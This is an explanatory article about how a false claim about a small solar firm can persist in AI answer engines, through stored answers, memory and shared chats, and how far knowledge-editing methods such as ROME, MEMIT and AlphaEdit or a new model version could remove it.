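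One case closely resembled Tarn Hill's problem. When asked about a rumored lawsuit, ChatGPT cited the official page and said the claim was false. The question itself introduced the claim, and Makosiewicz describes no planted story about a lawsuit. This suggests that a denial can work when no page makes the false claim, but it is only one answer from one product.

Most of the experiment tested the harder case where a denial competes with detailed false pages. Search Engine Journal argued that many questions called for specifics, which the false stories supplied and the official page often withheld. For example, the false stories invented production figures that the official page declined to give. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* dates this critique to 28 December 2025, less than three weeks after the original article.

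Makosiewicz also introduced the denials and the false stories together, so the test can't isolate the effect of the denials. ChatGPT was already answering nearly every question correctly before either appeared.

A question-and-answer format may not help much by itself. The website that published Bernstein's article also summarizes a study by two University of Toronto researchers. They collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Pages with question-and-answer sections seemed to receive 18.1% more citations in comparisons between different websites, but the advantage disappeared in comparisons between pages on the same website.

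A title that matched the user's question and a paragraph that matched it closely still mattered in that comparison. But all the content features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in which pages ChatGPT cited, compared with 32% for the engine's retrieval step.

Tarn Hill's best option is a page titled "Is the attorney general suing Tarn Hill Solar?" The first paragraph should say that the lawsuit is against Tarn Hill Home Finance, a separate company, and link to the court notice. Using both full names in each sentence would help each sentence keep its meaning if the engine splits up the page.

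A denial could help even if it doesn't settle the matter, because an AI system may decline to answer when its sources conflict, according to Bing. But an engine may not retrieve the page with the denial when someone asks only whether Tarn Hill is a good installer.

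## How long can a stored summary outlive its source?

Suppose the blogger has corrected the post about Tarn Hill Solar and the new text has reached the index. The homeowner could still read about the lawsuit if the engine stored last week's answer and shows it again.

Operators store answers because writing new ones is slow and expensive, and because many questions recur. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) notes that searching, downloading pages and writing an answer routinely takes more than three seconds. Its simulation allows 0.005 seconds for returning a stored answer. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) estimates that about a third of web searches and chatbot queries repeat or closely resemble earlier ones, although the search studies behind that figure are more than 20 years old.

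### Exact caches and similarity caches

An exact cache stores each answer under the wording of the question. ServiceNow's *Caching for Now Assist Q&A Genius Results* (2026) describes one in workplace search software. An employee who searches for "avoiding scams" doesn't get the answer stored for "how to prevent scams". A false answer in an exact cache reaches only people who type the same question, but every other wording can have its own false answer.

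A similarity cache, also called a semantic cache, reuses a stored answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to one already answered. It turns each question into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as a perfect match. If the score reaches a threshold, say 0.90, the engine shows the stored answer. Otherwise it writes a new answer and stores it. One false answer about Tarn Hill can therefore reach customers who phrase the question in dozens of different ways.

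*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that large services often keep two stores of answers. One fills automatically as people ask questions. The other holds answers that a larger model or human reviewers prepared in advance for the most common questions. Answers about a small solar firm would almost certainly go into the automatic store. A false claim about a celebrity could get into the prepared store and stay there until the operator replaced it. Singh and colleagues propose copying prepared answers into the automatic store under new wordings of the question, and those copies could outlast the original.

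### How expiry and deletion end a false claim

Suppose a crawler visits the blogger's post every 7 days, and the engine discards each stored answer 2 days after writing it. The blogger corrects the post just after a visit, so the old text stays in the index for almost 7 days. If someone asks about Tarn Hill shortly before the next visit, the engine stores a false answer that expires almost 9 days after the correction.

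The average delay is half as long. The blogger is equally likely to make the correction at any point between the crawler's visits, so the wait for the next visit averages 3.5 days. The stored answer then has 1 day left on average, which makes 4.5 days in total. This assumes that people ask often enough that an answer is always stored. If hardly anyone asks about Tarn Hill, usually no answer is stored, and the delay is just the wait for the crawler.

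How long a stored answer lasts also depends on when its expiry period starts. ServiceNow's similarity cache drops an answer once nobody has used it for seven days, so an answer that someone uses every week could last indefinitely. Administrators can also "pin" an answer to exempt it from this purge.

Deleting the stored answer on request helps only if the engine already has the corrected page. If the operator deletes Tarn Hill's answer on day 3, the engine will write the same false answer from the old text when the next customer asks. If the operator deletes it just after the crawler's visit, the worst case falls from 9 days to 7.

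Cloudflare sells a search tool that companies can run on their own content. The tool links each stored answer to the passages behind it and automatically clears the answer when those passages change, according to Cloudflare's *Similarity cache*. *FinCacheServe* (2026) proposes a stricter version for financial documents, which also checks the company, period and version of each filing before reusing an answer. Neither would catch the mix-up between Tarn Hill Solar and Tarn Hill Home Finance, because the pages behind it won't change.

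An engine may store the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Mansoor and colleagues designed a cache called FreshCache that keeps answers, lists of page addresses and page text separately. It estimates the chance that each item is out of date and reuses the item only while that chance is within a limit. For slowly changing facts, including those about companies, the simpler version of FreshCache assumes that half of all pages change within 16 days. Its published formula then gives these maximum ages:

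| Stored item | Highest permitted chance of being out of date | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10% | 1.6 days |
| List of page addresses | 20% | 4.3 days |
| Page text | 35% | 9.9 days |

FreshCache could therefore write a new answer from page text that was nearly 10 days old, then reuse that answer for another day and a half. Because the lifetimes of successive copies add up, a false claim could survive for up to about 11.5 days after the system last downloaded the page, even though the answer itself was never more than 1.6 days old.

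A similarity cache adds the risk of deleting too little. Suppose the engine has stored false answers to "is Tarn Hill Solar in trouble?" and "has the state sued Tarn Hill Solar?" The two questions have a similarity of 0.86, below the threshold of 0.90, so each has its own entry. A third question, "is Tarn Hill Solar in legal trouble?", scores 0.94 against the first and 0.91 against the second. The operator deletes the first entry after the owner complains about it. The next person to ask the third question gets the second entry, which still contains the false claim about a lawsuit.

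Cloudflare's tool avoids this problem with a command that clears every stored answer at once. For a public answer engine with millions of users, regenerating those answers would take a lot of computing. It would take less to search the stored answers for the company's name and delete every answer that contains the claim, whatever question it was filed under.

### How often a cache gives the wrong answer

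A reused answer can be wrong because its source page has changed or because the new question needs a different answer. Mansoor and colleagues measured how often pages had changed by downloading them again after 24 hours. With a similarity cache that used fixed expiry times, 14.9% of reused answers relied on a page that had changed. The simpler version of FreshCache reduced this to 3.3%, and the version with a trained risk model reduced it to 0.1%. But on two outside sets of questions, the trained version reused far fewer answers.

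Most of those changes, such as a new banner, were harmless. A small language model classified only 34.3% of them as making the stored answer wrong, which would reduce the 14.9% to about 5%. The lower figure doesn't apply to the blogger's correction, which changes the fact that the answer got wrong.

For the second problem, operators can set a limit on the share of users who receive a wrongly reused answer. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on five streams of queries. A seemingly strict fixed threshold of 0.97 stayed within the limit in 9 of the 15 combinations and exceeded it about tenfold in the worst one. Their method, which keeps checking a sample of its decisions, stayed within the limit in all 15.

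Similar names make this worse. A customer of the lender asks whether Tarn Hill is being sued, and the engine correctly answers that the attorney general has sued the company. If the cache then reuses that answer for a question about the solar firm, a true claim becomes a false one. FreshCache guards against this by comparing the names in the two questions. On 20 pairs chosen to be confusing, similarity alone would have allowed all 20 mix-ups, and the name check stopped 15. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a system that requires several separate checks to agree before reusing an answer. It rejected all 146 near-miss questions in its test, while similarity alone would have accepted them all. It also failed to recognize seven genuine paraphrases.

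A cache with a low error rate can still preserve a false claim, because many of these limits measure an answer's agreement with the model rather than its truth. If the model would write the lawsuit sentence again today, last week's cached copy counts as correct. In a test in *Many Steps into One* (2026), 62% to 92% of the answers a similarity cache reused were wrong, about the same rate as the model's fresh answers.

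### What is known about public answer engines

The best measurements are of stored web pages rather than stored answers. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues published test pages containing secret codes, asked AI services about them, then changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers still reflected the old one.

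These tests mostly used the companies' developer interfaces, but the ChatGPT and Claude apps also reused a page they had downloaded for a different user's question. Tarn Hill's owner therefore can't get around an old copy by using a friend's account. The blogger has little control either, because the services mostly ignored the standard instruction that limits how long a copy may be kept. Anthropic's service began to follow the strictest form of that instruction on the test pages in mid-October 2026, but did not follow it consistently elsewhere.

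The services also stored errors from pages that failed to load. Anthropic's was still reporting a page as broken when the researchers last checked, about 11 hours after they had repaired it. A blogger who takes a post offline while correcting it could therefore keep the correction out of some answers for 11 hours or longer.

When Chen and colleagues asked Google's developer service for constantly changing public numbers, such as a cryptocurrency's latest block number, its answers were almost always current. That test doesn't establish how AI Overviews work. Ahrefs studied overviews partly to find out whether Google caches the popular ones. Linehan reports practically no relationship between how popular a search was and how often its overview changed, and concludes that such caching is unlikely, though reuse for a few hours remains possible.

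Some evidence suggests that Google's overviews lag behind its index. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024) collected examples from search consultants Lily Ray and Glenn Gabe. Ray found an overview that displayed text from a page whose owner had blocked Google's crawler. Gabe found overviews that cited pages Google had removed from its ordinary results as a penalty. Gabe's example disappeared later the same day and Ray's about 24 hours later, but the marketing firm Stan Ventures says Ray reported penalized pages lasting "weeks, even months" in overviews.

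In 2026, Gabe checked a site that Google had just removed and found it in neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Gabe concluded Google had probably ended the lag, which had sometimes lasted a few days. The evidence is very thin, with mainly a few screenshots showing the lag and only one site suggesting that it ended. All these examples involve removed or blocked pages, and Google may handle edited pages differently. A commenter quoted by PPC Land complained that overviews still used a page's old text weeks after the ordinary results had updated.

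The consultancy Dejan suspects that AI Mode reads from its own store. *AI Mode & Page Indexing* describes a test in which Dejan deleted a page, let AI Mode find it missing, and then restored it. AI Mode still reported the page as missing. That could mean AI Mode has a separate store, or only that the earlier failure was saved, like the failures Chen and colleagues found.

Operators of public answer engines rarely publish how long they keep stored summaries. The search engine Brave tells developers that it caches summaries "for a limited time" but gives no figure. It says it will try to provide an uncached result on request but doesn't guarantee one. DuckDuckGo explains how its Search Assist feature writes answers but not whether it stores them. *Generating and processing summaries of search results using a language model*, a Microsoft patent by Zhou, Jin and colleagues granted in May 2026,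 covers storing search summaries, reusing them for similar queries and rewriting them periodically. Microsoft has therefore considered this kind of caching, but the patent doesn't show whether Bing uses it.

The clearest exceptions are tools that companies run on their own documents. Cloudflare stores an answer for 48 hours by default and lets customers choose anything from 10 minutes to 6 days. ServiceNow publishes its seven-day rule. A public answer engine could publish the same kind of figure, so that Tarn Hill's owner would know when to test again.

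### Panels, shared chats and chatbot memory

A false claim can also persist outside the answer cache. Google often shows an entity panel, a box of basic facts about a person or company, beside its results. The panel draws on a database, so deleting a stored answer doesn't change the panel. If it lists the wrong founder for Tarn Hill, the owner has to report that separately. An answer engine that uses the same database could repeat the mistake.

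A shared chat link usually opens a saved copy of a conversation. If the homeowner sent neighbors a link to the answer about the lawsuit, the neighbors would see the old text until the homeowner or the operator removed it. If a search engine indexes a public link, other engines can retrieve the false answer too.

Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations. If the homeowner asks for a list of local installers in June, the chatbot might warn against Tarn Hill because of the lawsuit they discussed in March. Deleting the original message may not be enough, since later replies could have repeated the claim. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes recording which earlier messages the model received before writing each reply, so that the system can trace and delete everything that depended on the original message. Few systems seem to do this. Several memory designs compared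 in *PACMI* (2026) have no explicit step for deciding that an old memory is no longer valid. Tarn Hill's owner can't see the homeowner's chat history, and a test from a new account would not reveal the problem.

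## Can one fact be changed inside the model?

Suppose the false claim about Tarn Hill Solar is in the model's weights. The blogger has corrected the post, the index holds the new text and the operator has deleted every stored answer, but the model can still generate the claim that the state is suing the firm. Knowledge editing is an attempt to fix this by changing a trained model's output about one fact without retraining it.

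Researchers can change a single fact in seconds in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Edits to simple facts, such as the city of a firm's head office, often work as intended. The success rate drops when people ask about the fact in ordinary ways, and an accusation is harder to change than a city. After a thousand edits, some models can no longer answer general knowledge questions.

### Writing one new fact

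A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the numbers that represent the name inside the model, which usually spoiled the answer. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back.

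The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single state in the 15th layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers inferred that certain middle layers take in a pattern of numbers that identifies a subject and return a pattern that carries facts about it.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore treats one weight matrix in such a layer as a store of keys and values. The key is the pattern for the name, and the value is the pattern that the matrix returns. Suppose the model completes "Tarn Hill Solar is based in" with "Denver", but the firm is in Boise. ROME writes the new pair like this:

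Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

| Symbol | Meaning | For Tarn Hill Solar |
|---|---|---|
| W | The weight matrix before the edit | Returns a pattern that leads to "Denver" |
| Ŵ | The matrix after the edit | Returns a pattern that leads to "Boise" |
| k | The key | The pattern for the firm's name |
| v | The new value | The pattern that leads to "Boise" |
| C | A summary of the keys that occur in ordinary text | Estimated once from Wikipedia and reused |
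| Λ | The gap between the new value and the current one, scaled to make the edit exact | The change from "Denver" to "Boise" |
| ᵀ and ⁻¹ | Transpose (here, turning a column of numbers into a row) and matrix inverse | |

ROME first finds k by putting short random openings in front of the firm's name, running the model on each, and averaging the patterns at the last token of the name. It then finds v with an optimization program, which adjusts the layer's output until the model predicts "Boise", while keeping the model's predictions after "Tarn Hill Solar is a" close to what they were. Without that constraint, the edit might also change the model's prediction that the firm is a solar installer.

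Multiplying the new matrix by the key gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v, so the layer now returns the pattern for Boise. The method is called rank-one because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

The edit also affects other names, to the extent that their keys resemble k. If every key has length 1 and C is left out, the output for another name shifts by the same change multiplied by the similarity of the two keys. For example, if the key for Tarn Hill Home Finance, the unrelated lender, has a similarity of 0.6 to k, the lender's output shifts by 60% of the change, and the model may start to place the lender in Boise too. Including C reduces this spillover because it steers the change away from patterns that are common in ordinary text.

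### What counts as a successful edit

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines four tests. Other researchers often call the first efficacy and the third specificity.

| Test | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the edit take? | "Tarn Hill Solar is based in" now leads to "Boise" |
| Generalization | Does it hold under paraphrase? | "Where is Tarn Hill Solar's head office?" gets the same answer |
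| Locality | Does it leave other facts alone? | The lender's city and the installer's founder stay the same |
| Portability | Do its consequences follow? | The model puts the head office in Idaho |

ROME did well on the first three. Its developers tested it on 7,500 records from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts they built for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one every time, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. On similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

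The fourth test was harder because a ROME edit works in only one direction. Teaching the model that Tarn Hill Solar is in Boise doesn't add the firm to its answers about solar companies in Boise, so that requires a second edit.

Editing one fact can also cause the model to produce new false claims. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The researchers warn that even after a successful edit, a model will generate new claims that are plausible but probably false. Correcting one claim about a company could therefore introduce another false one.

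### Editing many facts at once

ROME, built to study how models store facts, edits one fact at a time. An operator with thousands of complaints would need a method that edits many at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which calculates the changes for many new facts together and spreads them over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it changes six layers. Each request must include a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "Tarn Hill Solar", "is based in" and "Boise".

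After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, going from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 consecutive edits with ROME, another editing method, it gave the new answer to 21.0% of the edited prompts and 19.6% of the paraphrases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so it still disturbs the old ones a little. With repeated rounds of editing, the disturbances add up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by restricting where the changes can go. The two methods calculate Δ, the matrix that they add to W, as follows:

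MEMIT: Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: Δ = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

K contains the keys of the new facts, one per column, and R contains the differences between the wanted values and those the matrix currently returns. In MEMIT, C₀ represents the facts already stored, and a larger C₀ protects them more but makes the new facts less accurately stored. AlphaEdit replaces this compromise with a projection, P. Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

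If the keys of all stored facts were arrows lying flat on a floor, P would make a change respond only to the vertical part of an arrow. The change would leave the stored facts alone but could still rewrite the value for an arrow that pointed slightly upward. Fang and colleagues estimate the "floor" from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and P keeps only the directions in which the keys of those facts barely extend.

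After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for reliability and 94.2% for generalization on CounterFact, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. But AlphaEdit's locality score fell to 67.9%, from 89.5% before any editing, which means the edits still disturbed many other facts. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers the directions used by the facts it sampled, so it may not protect facts about a small lender that Wikipedia has never mentioned.

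*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found nearly the same results with the original models. Performance held through 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. The method's advantage was less consistent on newer models, some of which arrange their layers differently. Heavy editing also weakened the models' general skills and changed how they refused unsafe requests.

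### Keeping edits outside the weights

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the corrections separately. The system in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) keeps a list of edits. For each question, a classifier estimates whether any edit applies. If one does, a second model uses it to generate the answer. Otherwise, the original model generates the answer.

Two later methods, GRACE and WISE, work inside the model. As *HoReN* (2026) describes them, GRACE stores internal patterns with their replacements, and uses a replacement when a new pattern is within a set distance of a stored one. WISE edits a spare copy of one weight matrix, and the system chooses between the copy and the original for each question.

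This makes an edit easier to undo. If an answer engine's operator stored a correction for Tarn Hill and later found it was wrong, deleting the entry would restore the old behavior. But these methods share a weakness with similarity caches. They depend on how well a new question matches the stored entries, according to *PRISM Edit* (2026). A correction filed under "Is the state suing Tarn Hill Solar?" may not change the answer to "Can I trust Tarn Hill Solar?"

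### Why an accusation is harder to remove than a city

The edit from Denver to Boise replaces one object with another. The false lawsuit claim has no true object to substitute, because no public authority is suing Tarn Hill Solar. The operator could try "nobody" as the new object, but that might make the model produce odd sentences, and it would strengthen the link between the firm's name and the topic of lawsuits. A different technique, unlearning, aims to remove a claim without replacing it, and usually takes further training. The standard editing tests swap one answer for another, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a method can remove a claim.

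The model may not store the false claim at all, because the error can come from a general link between solar sellers and lawsuits in the training data. Editing the facts about Tarn Hill could stop the false claim about that firm but leave every other small installer at risk of the same error.

Many other sentences imply the accusation. The model might write that Tarn Hill "settled with the state", "misled homeowners" or "is under investigation". It might leave the firm out of an answer about honest installers, or include it in a list of companies that the attorney general has sued. To produce that list, the model starts from the attorney general and recalls the firm, so an edit tied to the firm's name would probably not change it.

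An operator could edit several of these statements together, but they share one key, because the key depends on the subject's name, and each needs a different value. MEMIT-Merge looks for a single value that satisfies all the statements. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models edited this way recalled the new facts in the wording used for the edit, but often failed when a question or instruction involved the same facts.

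Using 200 examples and the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers explained the failure with two measurements. They measured the margin, which is how far they could disturb the new value before the model stopped giving the right answer. It averaged 92.9 for separate facts and 23.3 for several facts about one subject. They also measured how far a change of wording moved the layer's output. This shift averaged 26.1, which was larger than the 23.3 margin, so the edit failed.

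Part of the cause was C, the matrix that ROME and MEMIT include to protect other facts. It magnified small differences in wording. Replacing it with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4, which is within the margin. Liu and colleagues argue that the replacement is safe because the keys of different subjects barely overlap, with a similarity of about 0.04 in their example. The keys of two companies with "Tarn Hill" in their names could be much more similar. If so, an edit that corrects the false claim about the installer could also cause the model to generate false denials of the real lawsuit against the lender.

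A lawsuit is an event with a plaintiff, a defendant, a date and a complaint. When Ren and colleagues tried to edit events, most methods that change a model's weights did poorly even with a single edit and failed almost completely over a series of edits. AlphaEdit, which held up best in their tests on simple facts, got much worse.

### How edits perform when people ask normally

The high scores reported for early methods came partly from the way researchers tested them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the model and then asked the questions again in a more realistic way. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model from Meta. FT-M is a restricted form of ordinary training, and MEND uses a second network to predict the changes to the weights.

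| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

After a single edit, the six methods averaged 38.5% on the realistic test. The usual test inflated the scores mainly by giving the model help it would not have in real use. As the model wrote each word of its answer, the test fed it the correct preceding words, a practice called teacher forcing, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. The test also cut off the answer at the length of the correct one, which hid any false statements after that point.

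In a test with Llama 3 8B, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when answers could run to their natural end instead of being cut off. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day and then added that it ended at noon on April 2. An answer that began "No, the state is not suing Tarn Hill Solar" and then described the state's complaint would also pass the usual test.

GRACE's results show the weakness of separate memories. After 1,000 edits, it left the answers to unrelated questions unchanged, but it rarely applied the corrections in realistic use. The MEMIT result in the last column comes from edits made one by one. MEMIT works much better when it inserts all its facts in one batch, although no method scored above 30% when Yang and colleagues tried batches on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 edits.

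Newer methods have narrowed but not closed the gap. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on Llama 3 8B. Without teacher forcing, reliability fell from 96.2% to 78.0% for AlphaEdit, from 93.6% to 72.5% for RLEdit and from 89.9% to 58.5% for UltraEdit.

The researchers then gave the edited models a multiple-choice question with the old and new answers as options. The models chose the new answer much less often than their scores on the ordinary tests would suggest. In one example, an edited model wrote the new answer, "DC Universe", but chose its original answer, "New Gods", when given both options. The researchers call this surface compliance because the edit changed what the model wrote without fully replacing the old association.

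Like a multiple-choice test, a customer's question can put the old claim in front of the model, as in "Isn't Tarn Hill Solar being sued?" A retrieved page can do the same. Gu and colleagues found that a passage contradicting the edit could easily suppress it, so an uncorrected copy of the blogger's post could undo the operator's work. Repeated edits to the same facts also left traces that made later changes less reliable, which is a problem if an operator has to correct its own correction.

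Ren and colleagues ran all four tests using a second model to judge whether each answer had the right meaning. After a full series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit scored 69.5 out of 100 for reliability, 55.5 for generalization, 8.4 for locality and 8.6 for portability. An unedited model in the same study scored only 15.5 for locality, so the edited model's score is less bad than it looks. The portability score is more worrying for Tarn Hill, because a model that stops mentioning the lawsuit could still warn people not to sign a contract with the firm.

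Editing worked less well on models that write out their reasoning before answering. AlphaEdit averaged 24.2 over the four tests on a reasoning model based on Llama, compared with 35.5 on the ordinary model. Sometimes an edited model began with the new fact, then returned to the old one and made up an explanation to connect them.

The best-performing method in the study, SCR, stores corrections as text and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, leaving the model itself unchanged. On the reasoning model, after a series of edits, SCR scored 90 for both reliability and generalization and 45.3 for portability. AlphaEdit scored 46, 35 and 7.6, respectively.

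SCR makes each answer slower, because the system has to search the corrections and the model has more text to process. An answer engine already does both for web pages. For a claim like the one about Tarn Hill, a checked note in the retrieval index therefore looks more promising than a change to the weights, as long as the engine retrieves the note for indirect questions too.

### What a thousand edits do to the rest of the model

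An operator that fixed errors this way would have to keep editing the model as new people complained. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that models edited repeatedly with ROME and MEMIT lost other facts slowly at first, and then nearly all at once.

The more recent evidence is in some ways worse, because the usual tests can miss the damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to two open models and gave them MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. Guessing would score about 25%. Three of the five combinations of model and method ended up there:

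| Model | Method | MMLU score after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (unedited) | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, gentle settings | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 24.3% |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA, aggressive settings | 21.3% |

Two of the runs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did not collapse and are left out of the table. Every edit in the experiments succeeded and the locality scores looked normal, so an operator that checked only whether the false claims were gone could release a collapsed model.

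AlphaEdit's collapse is hard to reconcile with its stable results over 2,000 or 3,000 edits on Llama 3. Anand used a different model and estimated the stored facts from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, and the smaller sample may have weakened the protection of those facts. At the least, a method that works on one model needs to be tested again on another.

Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of damage. A layer's output carries strong signals in some directions and almost none in others. In the tenth layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest is about 40 million times the weakest. The relative effect of an edit in any one direction is:

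relative change = |c| / (σ/√n)

Here c is how far the edit moves the output in that direction, and σ/√n is the typical size of the signal there, calculated from n sample inputs. The researchers hypothesize that even a slight change in a direction with a tiny σ can overwhelm the original signal, and that further edits can add to the distortion. Larger distortions were associated with lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT, but the link for AlphaEdit was weak and could have been due to chance.

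The gentle LoRA settings left Qwen's general knowledge intact, but they made its confidence a less reliable guide to whether its decisions were right, and answer engines depend on that guide. Anand tested the model on facts that nobody had edited, using passages that agreed or disagreed with what it had learned. Its confidence was fairly reliable before editing. After editing, the error rate in the quarter of decisions where it was most confident rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

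Random changes to the weights harmed this ability less than MEMIT did, even though they cut the MMLU score to 37.3% and MEMIT left it at 60.5%, so general damage alone does not explain MEMIT's effect.

In a final test, the model received three documents for each question: a correct one, an outdated one and one written to mislead. The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. That fell to 47.1% after gentle LoRA editing and 45.4% after MEMIT. Real searches seldom return documents that conflict this evenly, so accuracy probably falls less in everyday use. The test also covered fewer than 200 facts.

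Still, it resembles Tarn Hill's position after the blogger's correction, when the new post competes with uncorrected copies. If the operator edits the model for a thousand other complainants but edits no facts about Tarn Hill, the model could become more likely to base its answers about the firm on an uncorrected copy.

Some researchers think long runs of edits can be safe. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined newer methods that still work after such runs and found that they all normalize their updates. This normalization rescales each new edit using running averages of the signals that drive the edits and of how much those signals vary. The rescaling keeps the changes from growing too large or repeatedly pushing in the same direction. Early edits help later ones succeed by improving the averages.

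Their own version, StableEdit, made 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and scored 90.6% for reliability and 88.4% for generalization on one set of facts. MEMIT scored 0.1% on both. After 500,000 edits on another set, StableEdit scored 72.4% for reliability and 66.9% for generalization. The longest runs reached 2 million edits. The researchers tested general ability up to 30,000 edits, and the model stayed close to its original level on five language tasks, such as judging sentiment and grammar.

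These results are good evidence that a thousand edits need not ruin a model, but weaker evidence that the corrections would hold up in conversation. Ma and colleagues report 90.1% reliability for UltraEdit, the method that StableEdit refines. That is close to the 89.9% that Gu and colleagues measured with teacher forcing, and far above the 58.5% they measured without it. StableEdit's scores may be inflated in the same way. The five language tasks also don't test the ability that Anand found to be damaged, deciding which of several conflicting documents to believe.

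### Seconds to edit, longer to release

Computing an edit is fast. On Llama 3 8B, Ma and colleagues timed AlphaEdit at about 6 seconds per edit, StableEdit at 0.1 seconds and UltraEdit at 0.07. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model, or about 1 to 3 seconds each. Larger models would take longer, but computing time would still be a small part of the correction delay.

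In the earlier 25-day example, making the fix took only four days, so even an instant edit would leave Tarn Hill's owner waiting 21 days. These methods insert false facts, such as those in CounterFact, as readily as true ones. The operator would therefore still have to assess the complaint, because a company that really had been sued could ask for the same edit.

Checking an edited model also takes more work than checking a corrected page. The operator has to ask the usual range of questions about the accusation and also test facts about similarly named companies, general knowledge and the handling of conflicting pages, since a model can fail on any of these even when the edit looks perfect. Testing edits in batches would make sense, but the first complainant would have to wait until the last edit in the batch was ready.

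Every model needs its own edit because the keys, values and weights differ between models. An operator that runs a small model for quick answers and a large one for difficult questions has to correct and test both. A replacement model would start without either edit.

None of these studies reports that Google, OpenAI, Perplexity or any other major provider has used knowledge editing to correct a public product. The experiments used open models with between 1 and 20 billion weights, and in 2025 Yang and colleagues described the effectiveness of editing in real applications as unexplored. A provider could be editing its models without announcing it, and Tarn Hill's owner couldn't tell from the answers. The owner can't make the edit either, because only the provider can change the weights of a private model.

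## Does a new model version remove the claim?

Tarn Hill Solar's owner can't edit the model, but the developer will probably replace it within months. The new version may drop the lawsuit claim, keep it, or pick it up for the first time, depending on how the developer made that version and which pages went into its training data.

### What a new version can be

Full retraining starts from random weights, so nothing passes directly from the old model to the new one. OpenAI seems to have built GPT-6 Astra this way, since its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier one. If the false post and all its copies are missing from the new training data, the new model can't learn the claim from that data, though it could still guess that a solar firm in trouble is facing a lawsuit. Full retraining is also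 slow. The owner would first have to wait for the developer to begin a new round, and Astra came out about four months after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text mostly ends.

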